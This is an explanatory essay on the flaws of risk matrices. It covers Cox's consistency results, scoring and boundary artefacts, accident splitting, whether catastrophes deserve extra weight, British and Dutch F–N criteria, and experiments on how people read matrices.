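One of Cox's examples, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* retells, compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. Under the American military standard MIL-STD-882C, both leaks would arguably count as frequent, so the larger one gets high priority and the smaller one medium. Cox considers this order wrong because the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. But someone might think ten pounds at once is worse than 840 separate ounces, perhaps because soil can break down small amounts. The matrix's order is right if the weight on consequence, meaning the power to which leak size is raised, is above about 1.33.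 Even then it is right only by luck, since the top likelihood band doesn't distinguish an event that happens 840 times a week from one that happens once.

A grid designed to give extra weight to catastrophes will break Cox's axioms. The IEC's 2009 grid, which gives extra weight to consequence, is an example. Suppose that each level is ten times the one below, that consequence level 6 starts at £100 million and that likelihood level B starts at 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £100 million then has priority I, and a 1 in 100 chance of losing £1 million has priority II. Both have an expected loss of £10,000, and their cells cover the same range of expected losses, so consistent colouring would require the same priority for both.

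The same grid is consistent at other weights on consequence. If its 30 cells are ranked by p × c^a, where p and c are the lowest likelihood and consequence in each cell, then for any a between 1.5 and 2 every priority I cell ranks above every priority II cell, and so on down to priority V. A designer who wanted to weight consequence this way could defend the whole grid.

Some of Cox's results hold for any weight a above zero. The proof about the lowest row requires only that the measure of risk approach zero as likelihood does, and p × c^a meets this condition. Red cells still cannot be next to green ones, and the matrix still needs a third colour. Risks with the same colour are still tied.

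The single permitted 4×4 colouring satisfies weak consistency only when a is exactly 1. At a = 2, for example, a 24 per cent chance of losing £95 million outranks a 55 per cent chance of losing £55 million, but the matrix colours the first green and the second red. Designers who wanted a weight of 2 could keep the colours and move the boundaries between consequence levels to £50 million, £71 million and £87 million, because the widths of the consequence categories determine the weight given to consequence.

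The finding about negative correlation still holds in a weaker form. For any weight, the 2×2 matrix ranks some set of risks backwards, but which set depends on the weight. At a = 2, with risks spread evenly along the line in the example, the matrix gets about a fifth of the comparisons between low and medium risks right, which is still much worse than chance.

### A test with infected blood

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether the problem appears in real data. They chose infections that patients can catch from donated blood, because hospitals had worked hard to make the most serious ones rare. They used estimates of how common 12 infections were in Canada between 1987 and 1996, mostly among blood donors, and gave each infection a severity score from 10 to 100,000 based on its complications, death rate and treatments. They then placed the infections in a matrix adapted from the National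 Health Service's, with logarithmic scales.

The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so Cox's condition held, but the matrix did not misrank any of the 12 infections between priority levels. Epstein–Barr virus, which 90 per cent of donors carried, had medium priority and a risk (frequency multiplied by severity) of 90. All the low-priority infections had a risk between 0.003 and 3, a thousandfold range that the matrix showed as one colour.

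Misrankings appeared only after Vatanpour and colleagues fitted a curve to the data and generated four extra points in a gap where they had no infections. Two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, fell in the medium category, while TT virus, a common infection with low priority, had an estimated risk of 10. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data. They advised using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

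The test is small, and its standard of correctness also depends on a value judgement. HIV had low priority because its frequency was one in a million, which gave a risk of 0.1. At a = 2, HIV would have a risk of 10,000 and Epstein–Barr virus 9,000, so the matrix would have ranked the two in the wrong order without any generated data. Scoring HIV as a thousand times as severe as Epstein–Barr virus is also a value judgement, and another team might have chosen a larger ratio.

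### Replies to Cox

One reply is that logarithmic axes remove much of the problem. In *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, a presentation to chemical engineers, Baybutt (2015) blames linear axes for the overlap between cells that are supposed to cover separate ranges of risk, and recommends logarithmic ones. Levine makes a similar case in the proposal mentioned earlier.

The matrix in MIL-STD-882E shows that this can work. With the loss and probability bands given earlier, high-priority risks have an expected loss of at least $10,000 and low-priority risks have one below $1,000. The matrix therefore satisfies weak consistency, and it does so for any consequence weight above 0.5. But red cells are still not allowed in the lowest row when the axes are logarithmic, because the lowest band usually includes zero, as "less than one in a million" does.

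Risk matrices also don't help much with risks whose likelihood and consequence are negatively correlated. These risks tend to lie along a diagonal of the grid, where many cells have the same colour. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine's view that matrices are then "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

Talbot (2017), a practitioner, defends matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?* Talbot accepts Cox's findings but argues that most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix on its own, and that choosing treatments is the risk manager's job. In Talbot's view, a risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. This is a good defence of matrices as a first filter. It is weaker when the filter excludes risks, because in Cox's example of negative correlation the excluded risks are the larger ones. Talbot also claims that no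 tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. That goes too far, because a list of expected losses ranks every pair of risks whose figures differ, although the ranking will be wrong where the estimates are wrong.

Ball and Watt (2013) go further than Cox in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, they argue that the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence, so a matrix's colours should not be used in place of decisions. For example, neither axis shows the cost of a treatment.

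PrimaTech, a process safety company, gives a more technical reply. It says that designers can avoid reversals if they know the model of risk behind their matrix and assign priorities to match it. Vatanpour and colleagues describe an approach of this kind for drinking water in Alberta, Canada. It multiplies numerical scores for frequency and consequence and uses the product to place each risk in the matrix. This probably avoids results that are worse than chance, provided that the scores are sound.

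### Reversed scores and moved boundaries

Cox's results concern colours, but many organisations rank risks by multiplying level numbers, which causes further artefacts. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined this practice in the oil and gas industry in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*. From 527 papers in an industry database that mentioned risk matrices, they removed 120 from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and then dropped papers that repeated an example. This left 30 papers, all with matrices that broke at least one of Cox's requirements. Because the sample consists of examples published as good practice, it can't show how often a matrix led a company to a bad decision.

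Thomas and colleagues' main example, adapted from a 2010 article by Pritchard and colleagues in the magazine World Oil, is a well that loses fluid during drilling. The example has three possible bad outcomes and a matrix with six levels on each axis. Most of the 30 papers gave the highest number to the worst level, but five gave it the lowest. The table shows both methods, with the costs that Thomas and colleagues used as midpoints.

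| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3m | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $1.2m |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5m | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1.25m |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $2.5m |

If 6 is the worst score, the highest product comes first, so the team deals with fluid losses first and the blowout last. If 1 is the worst score, the lowest product comes first, and the blowout moves to the top. Neither order matches the ranking by expected loss, which puts the blowout first and fluid losses last.

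The reversal happens because, when scores are multiplied, moving up or down a level on one axis changes the product by the score on the other axis. For the blowout, one level of consequence changes the product by 2 points when 6 is the worst score and by 5 points when 1 is the worst. Adding the scores would avoid this, because reversing both scales turns each sum s into 14 − s, which leaves the ranking of the risks unchanged.

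The first order fits only consequence weights below 0.5, and the second fits only weights between about 0.74 and 0.97. An engineer who reversed the numbers would therefore change how heavily the ranking weighs consequence against likelihood, without having considered either weighting.

Thomas and colleagues then moved the boundaries between probability levels. They kept the lowest level at 1 per cent or less and made the upper limit of each following level n times the one before. With 6 as the worst score and the cost levels unchanged, small changes in n were enough to alter the order:

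| Outcome | n = 2.15 | n = 2.20 | n = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Loss of well control | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Blowout | 24 | 24 | 18 |

At n = 2.15, the boundary between levels 4 and 5 is 9.9 per cent, so a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the well is just above it. At 2.20, the boundary is 10.6 per cent, so the same risk drops a level and goes from first place to last. At 2.25, the blowout drops a level too. Widening the bands from 2.15 to 2.25 changes the weight that the grid implies by only about 6 per cent, which is far too little to explain the new order. When 6 was the worst score, moving the boundaries between cost levels in the same way did not change the ranking.

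Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the work, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold answered that they lead to "the wrong conversation". The drilling example supports Bratvold, since a team using the more common method would address fluid losses first and the blowout last.

### Splitting one risk into several

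A team must decide what counts as one risk before it rates anything. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst defines one safety issue as several accidents, each of which appears to have a lower risk.

Suppose a warehouse has a 1.5 per cent chance each year of a fire with critical consequences. The MIL-STD-882E matrix classes that likelihood as "probable" and gives the risk high priority. If the analyst instead lists five equally likely causes as separate risks, each has a likelihood of 0.3 per cent, which is "occasional" and gets serious priority. With 20 causes, each has a likelihood of 0.075 per cent, which is "remote" and gets medium priority. The warehouse is equally dangerous in all three cases, but the fire risk might be referred to a senior manager only in the first.

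No consequence weight can justify a change in ranking that comes from splitting one fire risk into several entries. If the fires are equally bad and never happen together, their values of p × c^a, where p is likelihood, c is consequence and a is the consequence weight, add up to the value for the single entry, whatever a is. A team can therefore check for splitting by adding up the likelihoods of all entries that lead to the same harm.

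There are still good reasons to list risks separately. Talbot points out that "compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage by a competitor, a briefcase stolen from a car or an email to the wrong person, and that these have different likelihoods and need different precautions. Talbot also splits a single hazard, a kitchen floor wet from a leaking pipe, into the risks of a minor injury, a major injury and a death, which makes each one easier to rate. But repairing the pipe would deal with all three, so the case for the repair depends on their total.

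### Choosing which outcome to rate

A rater who doesn't split a hazard by outcome must pick one outcome to represent it. Common choices are the most likely outcome and the worst credible one. Suppose a company uses the MIL-STD-882E matrix to compare a staircase with a conveyor belt, and counts a death as catastrophic, a permanent injury as critical, an injury that causes lost working time as marginal, and an injury that needs only first aid as negligible.

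| Hazard | Outcome rated | Chance per year | Cell | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Most likely: first aid | 15% | Frequent, negligible | Medium |
| Staircase | Worst credible: death | 1 in 20,000 | Remote, catastrophic | Serious |
| Conveyor belt | Most likely: lost working time | 3% | Probable, marginal | Serious |
| Conveyor belt | Worst credible: lost finger | 1 in 2,000 | Remote, critical | Medium |

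The conveyor belt ranks first if each hazard is scored by its most likely outcome, but the staircase ranks first if each is scored by its worst credible outcome. Using the worst credible outcome is cautious, but it doesn't show how cautious the company wants to be. It also leaves out lesser injuries, however common they are.

Designers rarely define "credible", which adds another boundary to the matrix. Talbot recommends using the worst credible outcome rather than the worst case, and says that a death from a slip is possible but not particularly credible. Talbot's example then uses the most credible outcome, which is a bruise, a graze or a sprain. In the staircase example, if a company ruled out outcomes rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year, it would have to exclude the death, and the rating would move at least one column towards the mild end.

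If the company rated every outcome of each hazard and kept the highest priority, the staircase and the conveyor belt would both be "serious", and their order would no longer depend on which outcome the rater chose. If the company has numbers for the harms, it can instead add up p × c^a for all the outcomes of each hazard. It would then have to state openly how cautious it is by choosing a.

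## Whether large disasters deserve extra weight

To choose the consequence weight a, a company has to decide whether one accident that kills 500 people is worse than 500 accidents that kill one person each. People who think it is worse are catastrophe-averse and want a weight above 1 in the ranking rule p × c^a. Of the two risks compared earlier, risk A, a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one person, has twice the expected deaths of risk B, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 500, but any weight above about 1.11 ranks B first.

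### Reasons for extra weight

The most common argument for extra weight is that disasters do harm that a count of deaths leaves out. After a large explosion, a government may close similar plants, insurers may stop covering them, and residents who no longer trust the regulator may ignore its next warning. The same number of deaths in separate accidents, spread over years and across a country, rarely has these effects.

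On this argument, risk B has the higher expected loss only if its disaster does other damage as bad as another 500 deaths. At £2.3 million per death, roughly the British value of a statistical life, that is £1.15 billion, which is believable for a disaster that shuts down an industry. But to justify a weight of 2, which counts 500 deaths as 250,000, the other damage would have to come to about £574 billion.

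*F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the engineering consultant Høj, makes the same check in Swiss francs. At 7 million francs per death, a weight of 2 implies that an accident with 1,000 deaths does nearly 7 trillion francs of indirect damage, while world output is less than 100 trillion francs a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage and adding it to the harm. This is better than raising *a* because the size of the damage is a question of fact, and because it avoids double counting in a matrix that already scores economic cost or public outrage.

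Some disasters also destroy the ability to recover. A city that loses a tenth of its people can rebuild, a village that loses nine-tenths of its people probably can't, and humanity could not recover from extinction. This is a good reason to give certain losses much more weight than their death tolls alone would justify, but a weaker reason to apply a constant exponent to the number of deaths. A constant exponent adds weight at every scale, including the step from one death to ten, where recovery is rarely in doubt.

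The last common reason for giving disasters extra weight is that estimates for rare events are unreliable, which Koessler and Schuett argue in the case of AI catastrophes. Engineers can check a 1 in 10 chance against accident records, but a 1 in 10,000 chance usually comes from a model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model for risk B missed a way for the plant to fail, and that the true chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. Risk B then has about 0.3 expected deaths a year and ranks above A even without any catastrophe aversion. The correction belongs in the likelihood rating, where better evidence can later reduce it.

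Someone who has made all these corrections may still think a disaster is worse than a series of small accidents with the same total harm, and that preference is the value judgement.

### The cost in expected deaths

The main argument against extra weight is that each death matters equally, and a government that gives large accidents more weight will accept more deaths overall. Suppose 200 towns each face both risks and can remove only one. With a weight of 1.2, they all remove risk B, and risk A then kills about 20 people a year, or 1,000 over 50 years. If they rank by expected loss, they remove risk A instead and should expect one disaster in those 50 years, which would kill 500. Catastrophe aversion therefore leads to about 500 more deaths.

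A supporter of extra weight can answer that one disaster in 50 years is only the average. There is a 37 per cent chance of no disaster in that time, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, which would kill at least as many people as the small accidents. A government might accept some additional expected deaths to avoid that possibility, but it should know that here it would be accepting 500.

The objection is strongest when the same people bear both risks. If each town has 10,000 residents, all equally exposed, risk A gives each resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year and risk B gives them a 1 in 200,000 chance. Residents who care only about their own survival would rather remove A, and a council that removes B instead leaves every resident in more danger than necessary.

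Residents may also care about what happens to others. A parent might accept a slightly higher chance of dying alone to avoid a smaller chance of dying together with the rest of the family. The argument also fails if different people bear the two risks, because removing A then helps some residents and harms others. The total number of lives is still a reason to remove A.

### Accidents as signals

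Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) made a different criticism of the exponent in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. Many analysts had proposed that the social cost of N deaths in one accident is a function of N^α, usually with α above 1. Slovic and colleagues drew on several empirical studies to argue that there was not enough evidence for any function of N. One reason they gave was that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A train crash with many victims may have little wider effect, because people understand railways and expect occasional crashes. But an accident at a new kind of plant may have enormous effects even if nobody dies, because people take it as a sign that worse ones will follow.

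The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but it led to much stricter regulation and turned many Americans against nuclear power. Any function of the form N^α, where N is the number of deaths, gives it a social cost of zero.

Small accidents can have a similar effect without a new technology. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes one in which four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The government then began licensing companies that run adventure activities, although few people had died in such activities before and regulators normally kept licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. A road crash that killed four people would not have led to such a change, but HSE explained that the public expects a very high standard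 of care from people who take children on these trips.

Designers who want to include social effects will do better to estimate them for each kind of accident than to use an exponent above 1. One argument for the exponent is that a matrix needs a simple rule and large accidents tend to shock people more than small ones, so it might be better than nothing as a rough average. But it raises the priority of every large accident, including the familiar ones, and misses small accidents that would cause alarm.

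### Fairness and catastrophe aversion

Keeney (1980) found in *Equity and Public Risk* that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risks fairly. He showed that anyone who ranks outcomes only by the number of deaths, and who prefers to balance risks equally between people, must also prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a certain number of deaths equal to the gamble's average.

Suppose two workers are assigned a dangerous repair. Under plan X, one of them does all the work and will certainly die, while the other is safe. Under plan Y, they share the work, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying.

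| Plan | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths | Average of c^a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25 × 2^a |

Most people who care about fairness would choose plan Y. But Y has the lower average harm only if 2^a is below 2, that is, if a is below 1. If a is above 1, plan X has the lower average harm because it rules out a double death.

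The conflict comes partly from counting only deaths. If the workers draw lots for the dangerous job, each has a 50 per cent chance of dying and there is never more than one death, so the plan is fair in advance and avoids the larger accident. It still leaves one person dead and the other unharmed. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, include the fairness of the process and the fairness of the resulting deaths as separate concerns in one model, along with the loss of life. A risk matrix has no place for either kind of fairness, unless its designers add rules about how much risk any one person may bear.

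In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested whether people preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of N or an independent risk of 1 in N for everybody. Most people in the study showed catastrophe aversion, meaning they preferred the certain single death to a gamble that might kill nobody or several people. This doesn't show that people would give up fairness to avoid a disaster, because if chance picks the victim, everyone has the same 1 in N risk in both cases.

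### Expected utility and risk-weighted utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, so it can reflect an attitude to risk only in the values it assigns to those outcomes. Under this theory, a person who is averse to catastrophes has to hold that each additional death in an accident is worse than the one before. If harm is the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, the 500th death counts about four times as much as the death of a lone victim. The extra weight is easy to defend if it represents damage to trust or the economy, but hard to explain to the lone victim's family if it represents the death itself.

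In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a different justification, arguing that a rational person may care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. The theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the value of each improvement, each multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster counts as only 81 per cent.

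Under this theory, someone can give every death the same weight and still want to avoid disasters. Suppose one policy leads to 100 deaths a year for certain, all in small accidents, and another carries a 1 in 10 chance each year of 1,000 deaths. Both have an expected 100 deaths a year. With r(p) = p², the second policy counts as (1 − 0.81) × 1,000 = 190 deaths, nearly twice as bad as the first.

The effect on a risk matrix depends on how cautious a person is. A single risk with probability p and harm c counts as (1 − r(1 − p)) × c. With r(p) = p², that is almost exactly 2pc when p is small, so the cautious person doubles every small probability however large the harm. Risk A counts as 0.19 deaths and risk B as 0.10, so A still ranks first. The effect is stronger with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), where a risk counts as √p × c, which ranks risks exactly as p × c² does. Buchak's theory can therefore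 support a consequence weight of 2 or a weight close to 1, and only the people concerned can settle which to use.

The philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have questioned whether such caution is rational. Both hold that people must maximise expected utility to be rational. Pettigrew also argues that ordinary expected utility theory can describe the preferences Buchak has in mind, and Briggs argues that people with those preferences lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects both arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

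Briggs's objection matters more for risk matrices, because ranking risks one at a time is a simplification of this kind. In Buchak's theory, the value of removing one risk can depend on every other risk the person faces. A government that faces a possible pandemic and a possible war might have to rank the risk of a dam failure differently than a government that faces neither. Someone who defends catastrophe aversion on Buchak's grounds should therefore judge a country's whole set of risks together, which a matrix can't do.

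### Tiny chances of vast harm

Extra weight has its largest effect on risks that are very unlikely but could kill enormous numbers of people. Suppose there is a 1 in a billion chance each year of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive. An accident that is certain to happen has the same rank if it kills p^(1/a) × c people, where p is 1 in a billion and c is 8 billion.

| Consequence weight a | Deaths in a certain accident of equal rank |
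|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 1.2 | About 250 |
| 2 | About 250,000 |

At a weight of 2, a government would have to put the 1 in a billion chance of extinction ahead of an accident that was sure to kill 200,000 people this year, which few people would accept. Even a weight of 1 can have surprising results if the harm is large enough. If extinction also counts as the loss of 100 trillion people who would otherwise have lived, then at a weight of 1 that chance is as bad as an accident sure to kill more than 100,000 people, instead of 8.

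One response is to ignore chances below a threshold, such as one in a billion. The designers then have to explain why a chance of 1.1 in a billion matters when 0.9 in a billion doesn't. An analyst could also push a risk below the threshold by splitting it into many scenarios, as in the earlier warehouse fire example.

Another response is to refuse some risks altogether. HSE says that society regards certain risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but it doesn't say how extreme they must be. Taken literally, the rule would forbid most large technologies, since a determined analyst can link them to some tiny chance of catastrophe. It is easier to apply when people can give up the activity without losing much.

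The figures may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a study reports a very small probability, the chance that the study is wrong may matter more than the reported figure. Suppose a study finds a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error. If such an error would make the true chance 1 in 10,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. This is a reason not to dismiss such risks, but also not to let a formula rank them automatically, because the result depends almost entirely on a guess about the error.

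### The British and Dutch limits

Regulators of dangerous industrial sites have had to choose a weight. Many use an F–N line, which limits how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen. On logarithmic axes, a site's risks form a curve that falls as N rises, and the site meets the limit if the whole curve stays below the line. If a site could have only one size of accident, the limit is an equal-risk line, so a slope of −1 means a consequence weight of 1 and a slope of −2 means a weight of 2.

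The British criterion began as a single point, which HSE proposed in 2001. An accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from Canvey Island, a group of chemical and fuel installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that after improvements it was only just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political decision about one place. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

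HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, turned the point into a line by assuming a slope of −1. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020) shows the resulting graph, which has a second line, a hundred times lower, below which risks are broadly acceptable.

The Dutch limit was much steeper. A 2004 decree on hazardous establishments gave reference values of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more.

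| Deaths | British limit per year, slope −1 | Dutch value per year, slope −2 | British limit divided by Dutch value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

At the British limit, a site with a single possible accident has 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. At the Dutch value, it has 0.0001 expected deaths a year if the accident would kill 10 people and 0.000001 if it would kill 1,000. The two countries agreed that larger accidents should be rarer but disagreed about how much rarer, and no study of chemical plants could have shown which was right.

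The limits also differed in legal force, though neither had much direct force. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide by a Dutch network of safety experts, explains that the Dutch line was only an orientation value, and municipalities had some freedom to exceed it. In Britain, HSE's guidance for inspectors said that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks that were a concern only because of how many people one accident could kill. HSE also preferred expected deaths to a measure with built-in aversion to large accidents, because recent research had questioned such measures.

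HSE has withdrawn that guidance but still publishes the 2001 document, with its 50-death criterion, as the approach its inspectors use. Large disasters can also get extra weight when costs are compared with benefits. Under British law, a company must take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes official guidance that this judgement should take account of large numbers of people dying at once. A regulator can therefore use a line with no catastrophe aversion and still demand more spending to prevent large accidents.

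On 1 January 2024, a new Dutch law replaced the assessment based on the F–N line with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, which are the zones around a site where an accident could kill people indoors (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). According to the Dutch network's guide, an evaluation had found that the line did not fit how officials and citizens thought about risk. The 2020 plan set the edge of each zone at the farthest distance at which any accident with a chance above 1 in a billion a year could kill, though experts were still discussing a threshold of 1 in 100 million.

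The new approach gives likelihood even less influence than the old line did, since an accident just likely enough to pass the cut-off can set the edge of a zone as easily as one a thousand times more likely. Authorities must still consider the old measure, group risk, which a municipal policy in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2026) defines as the yearly chance that at least 10 people die. The new policy rules of Provincie Zuid-Holland, which includes Rotterdam, also set an explicit orientation value.

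### Inconsistent results from F–N lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that criterion FN-lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, whatever their slope, because a regulator who uses one looks only at the point where a site's FN-curve is highest relative to the limit.

Høj gives an example of an unreasonable result, using a limit line that happens to match the British one. One site can have only a single size of accident, with a frequency exactly at the limit, so it has 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another site can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve touches the line at every whole number, so it has 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075, expected deaths a year. Both sites are equally tolerable under this line, although the second has about 7.5 times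 as many expected deaths. A third site with 0.011 expected deaths a year from a single size of accident would be rejected, while the second site would be accepted.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof of inconsistency. They take a limit of 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people. One system kills 10 people 0.1 times a year and another kills 100 people 0.01 times a year, so each is exactly at the limit. If a regulator assesses them together, the limit should double to 2/N. Accidents that kill 10 or more people then happen 0.11 times a year, which is 55 per cent of the joint limit of 0.2, so two systems that only just pass separately pass easily together.

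The reverse case is more worrying. If both accidents happen 50 per cent more often, each system exceeds its own limit by 50 per cent and fails. Together they have 0.165 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a joint limit of 0.2, and 0.015 a year with 100 or more deaths, against a joint limit of 0.02. The combined system passes, so a company could make two intolerable plants tolerable by presenting them as one.

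A regulator can reply that it decides what counts as one system. HSE applies its criterion to a whole site under one company's control, or to a whole pipeline or railway line, which stops companies from merging or splitting plants to suit themselves. But under this rule a 10-kilometre pipeline has the same limit as a 500-kilometre one, and the rule does not address the 7.5-fold difference in Høj's example. HSE itself admits that the method has drawbacks, but says it has been helpful "in the absence of much else" if used sensibly.

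Nicholls and Smith warn that companies deriving risk matrices from F–N lines will accept too much risk if they apply the British criteria to one accident scenario at a time, because those criteria cover a whole site. They report one proposal that assumes ten scenarios per site and divides the site's target by ten.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents after weighting each outcome. For accidents with frequencies f and deaths n, this is the sum of f × n^a, where the exponent a sets the weight given to larger accidents. Whatever the value of a, the total for two systems combined equals the sum of their separate totals, so the inconsistency disappears. Their argument is therefore an objection to F–N lines but not to catastrophe aversion, and a regulator who wanted the Dutch exponent of 2 could limit the sum of f × n² instead of using an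 F–N line.

Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, later found that sums of this kind give extra weight to disasters but don't account for uncertainty about how frequent the accidents are. If experts think an accident is equally likely to be a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 event, it gets the same score as one they know to be about a 1 in 2,000 event. Bedford adds another parameter that lets a regulator set aversion to uncertainty separately from aversion to disasters.

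### What people choose in experiments

Regulators could also ask the public. Sutherland and colleagues did so in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two online experiments that randomly assigned people to different formats. In the first, 1,426 people in Britain saw the risk of a flood in a city, shown either in one of three matrix designs or in a paragraph of text. The local government could afford to lower either the likelihood or the impact by one level, at the same cost, and participants chose which it should lower. They answered for three positions on the grid. Scores ranged from −1 (always choosing likelihood) to 1 (always choosing impact).

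The mean was 0.09, equivalent to a split of about 55 to 45 in favour of impact. The format made no detectable difference. Each level of likelihood was five times the one below. If the same was true of impact, both options would have cut the expected loss by the same factor, and choosing impact would suggest a weight above 1. But the impact levels had only verbal labels, from "limited" to "catastrophic", so participants may have imagined steps of very different sizes.

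In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues gave 1,273 people the same kind of information, with the levels labelled either 1 to 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone learned that each level was five times the one before. People with the larger labels correctly answered an average of 10.4 out of 18 questions about comparing risks, against 7.6 for the others. They still did better when the researchers left out the questions that participants could answer by reading the new labels off the axis.

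The low scores with ordinary labels are a reason to be careful with preferences people form while looking at an ordinary matrix, since many of them probably misjudged how far apart the levels were. Colours can distort choices too. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* (Sutherland and Protopopescu) describes further studies in which people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and the most numerate people were the most likely to do so. If designers ask people to choose between changes on a coloured matrix, the answers may therefore reflect the preferences the designers expressed in colouring it.

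Preferences like these can justify some catastrophe aversion in a public matrix, just as people's willingness to pay justifies a value of a statistical life. They show that the attitude is common, which gives an elected government reason to respect it. But they can't justify a particular weight, because the flood question didn't ask how much extra likelihood people would accept in return for a smaller impact. A narrow majority for impact is as consistent with a weight of 1.1 as with a weight of 2.

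The survey answers also don't show that people would accept more deaths in small accidents to avoid a disaster, because the question didn't mention that trade-off. An agency that wants to rely on public preferences should include it in the question, for example by asking whether people would accept about 1,000 deaths in small accidents over 50 years to avoid a disaster that would kill 500.

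## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Members of the public would disagree about a question like that, and so would the officials and experts who fill in a matrix. A matrix can show only one ranking, so someone has to combine their views. The best way to do this depends on what they disagree about.

### Facts, exchange rates and consequence weights

Two people can rank the same risks differently because they disagree about a fact, such as how often dams fail, about an exchange rate between harms, such as how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a wetland, or about the consequence weight a. Only disagreement about facts should shrink as people share evidence.

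Suppose one engineer has seen 2 failures in 1,000 dam-years (one dam watched for one year is a dam-year) and estimates that this type of dam has a 1 in 500 chance of failing each year. Another has seen 1 failure in 5,000 dam-years and estimates 1 in 5,000. Both then receive a new record of 10 failures in 20,000 dam-years. Adding it to what they had already seen, the first engineer has 12 failures in 21,000 dam-years, or 1 in 1,750, and the second has 11 in 25,000, or about 1 in 2,270. Their estimates, which had differed tenfold, now differ by about 30 per cent.

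No such record bears on whether preventing a death is worth £2 million or £10 million, or whether a should be 1 or 1.5.

People may still disagree about the facts, perhaps because the evidence is thin or one side distrusts the people who collected it. Goossens and Cooke argue in *Expert judgement* that experts facing real uncertainty would disagree even if none of them had a stake in the result.

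Value judgements can change too, when someone hears a good argument or learns what a harm is like for the people who suffer it. But discussion may change them only a little. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a panel whose members judged 41 descriptions of ill health on their own, discussed them, and could then revise their answers. They changed 16 of 441 answers, or 3.6 per cent.

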